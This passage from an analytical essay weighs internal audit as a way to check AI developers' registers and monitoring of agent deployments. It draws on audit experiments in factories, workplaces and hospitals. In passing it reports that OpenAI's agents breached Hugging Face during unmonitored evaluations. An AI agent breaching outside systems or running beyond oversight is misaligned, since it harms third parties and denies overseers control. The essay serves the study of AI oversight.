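1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.05

The true share is therefore probably between 80% and 90%. If each job took half an hour to trace, the test would take 100 hours, which is not much time for a company that runs agents around the clock.

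The 85% is a share of jobs, not deployments, and a dangerous experiment that runs a single job would almost never appear in the sample. To estimate the share of deployments, the auditor would have to group the jobs by deployment and then sample the groups. Grouping is difficult if many workloads share one login, as they did at OpenAI.

### Independence, speed and other objections

Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that people may see an in-house audit team as the company checking its own work. An outside firm would look more independent, but it would know less about the company and need wide access to its secrets. They favor an in-house chief audit executive who can bring in outside specialists and restrict what each one sees.

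Their comparison rates audits as most independent when they are outsourced or when in-house auditors bring in specialists, though they warn about commercial conflicts. The Gujarat results suggest that this warning is serious, because the auditors there were also outsiders and most violations still went unreported. An AI company's board could reduce the commercial pressure on auditors by choosing the auditor itself, fixing the fee for several years and paying a second team to repeat some of the checks. Assigning auditors at random would require a pool shared by several developers, and probably a regulator or an industry body to run it.

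METR's investigation at OpenAI avoided one of the two pressures in Gujarat, because METR took no payment, but OpenAI still decided whom to invite.

Audits are also slow compared with the pace of AI releases. Companies normally audit high-risk areas about once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would happen about once every three releases. Even their "rapid" reviews take six to eight weeks. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face four days after evaluations resumed. An audit could not have caught that attack in progress, but one in the spring might have revealed that nobody was monitoring the evaluations.

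Continuous auditing, in which software constantly tests the controls, would be faster, but it would also start to resemble the monitoring it is supposed to check. If both relied on the same logs, neither would detect a workload missing from them.

Audits also take time from the people they examine, which can leave a safety team less time to look for problems. Gomez and colleagues describe interviews, document requests and follow-up on repairs, and warn that auditing too often leads to "assurance fatigue". Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI, so a company might recruit its auditors from the safety team. Those auditors would at first be checking controls they had helped design, unless the company made them wait before auditing their old work.

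The strongest reason to doubt internal audit is that JPMorgan had it in 2012, as large banks normally do, and still suffered the London Whale losses. One failure is weak evidence against a practice that thousands of companies use, but no experiment comparable to the one in Gujarat seems to have tested whether internal audit reduces harm.

### From factories and hospitals to AI

The Gujarat method depended on a second measurement that was hard to dispute. Particulate matter has a legal limit, and two people with the right equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney. An AI company can check the first two links almost as reliably, because a job is either running or not, and its deployment either has a listed owner or doesn't. Judging what the job is doing is less reliable, because two reviewers could read the same transcript and disagree about whether an agent was exploring or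 misbehaving, just as doctors disagree about whether treatment caused a complication.

AI is easier to audit than a hospital in one respect. Physicians could identify harm only if a nurse or doctor had written something about it in the patient's record, so the inspector general's 14% probably overstated the share of harm that the reporting systems captured. But when logging is on, software can record everything an AI agent does, and another model can search the logs.

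The reasons for not reporting also differ. Most unreported harm in hospitals seems to have been missed because staff did not recognize it as reportable, so clearer definitions should help. The Gujarat auditors knew what a violation was and had a financial reason to hide it, which definitions alone would not change. AI developers probably have both problems. One researcher might ignore a strange message board without realizing it should be reported, while another might leave a promising experiment off the register because a review would delay it by a month. A company that doesn't know which problem is larger could introduce clearer rules first and repeat its count. If the gap between what was reported and what the count found hardly shrinks, incentives are probably the larger cause.

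The experiments also relied on governments that could punish the violations they found. California's inspectors can fine an employer and Gujarat's regulator can shut down a factory, but an internal auditor can only tell the board. If the board does nothing, project teams will soon learn that audits have no consequences, and the effects on their behavior may be much smaller than those in California or Gujarat.

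Researchers are unlikely to repeat these trials across AI developers, because there are too few companies. The California study needed more than 800 workplaces to detect a 9.4% change. But one large developer may have hundreds of projects. It could tell a random half of its teams to expect surprise checks of their register entries, then search the machines used by both halves for unregistered deployments. Teams talk to each other, so some in the other half would correct their entries too, and the comparison would understate the effect. The trial would still measure directly whether checking makes people report more of what they are running.
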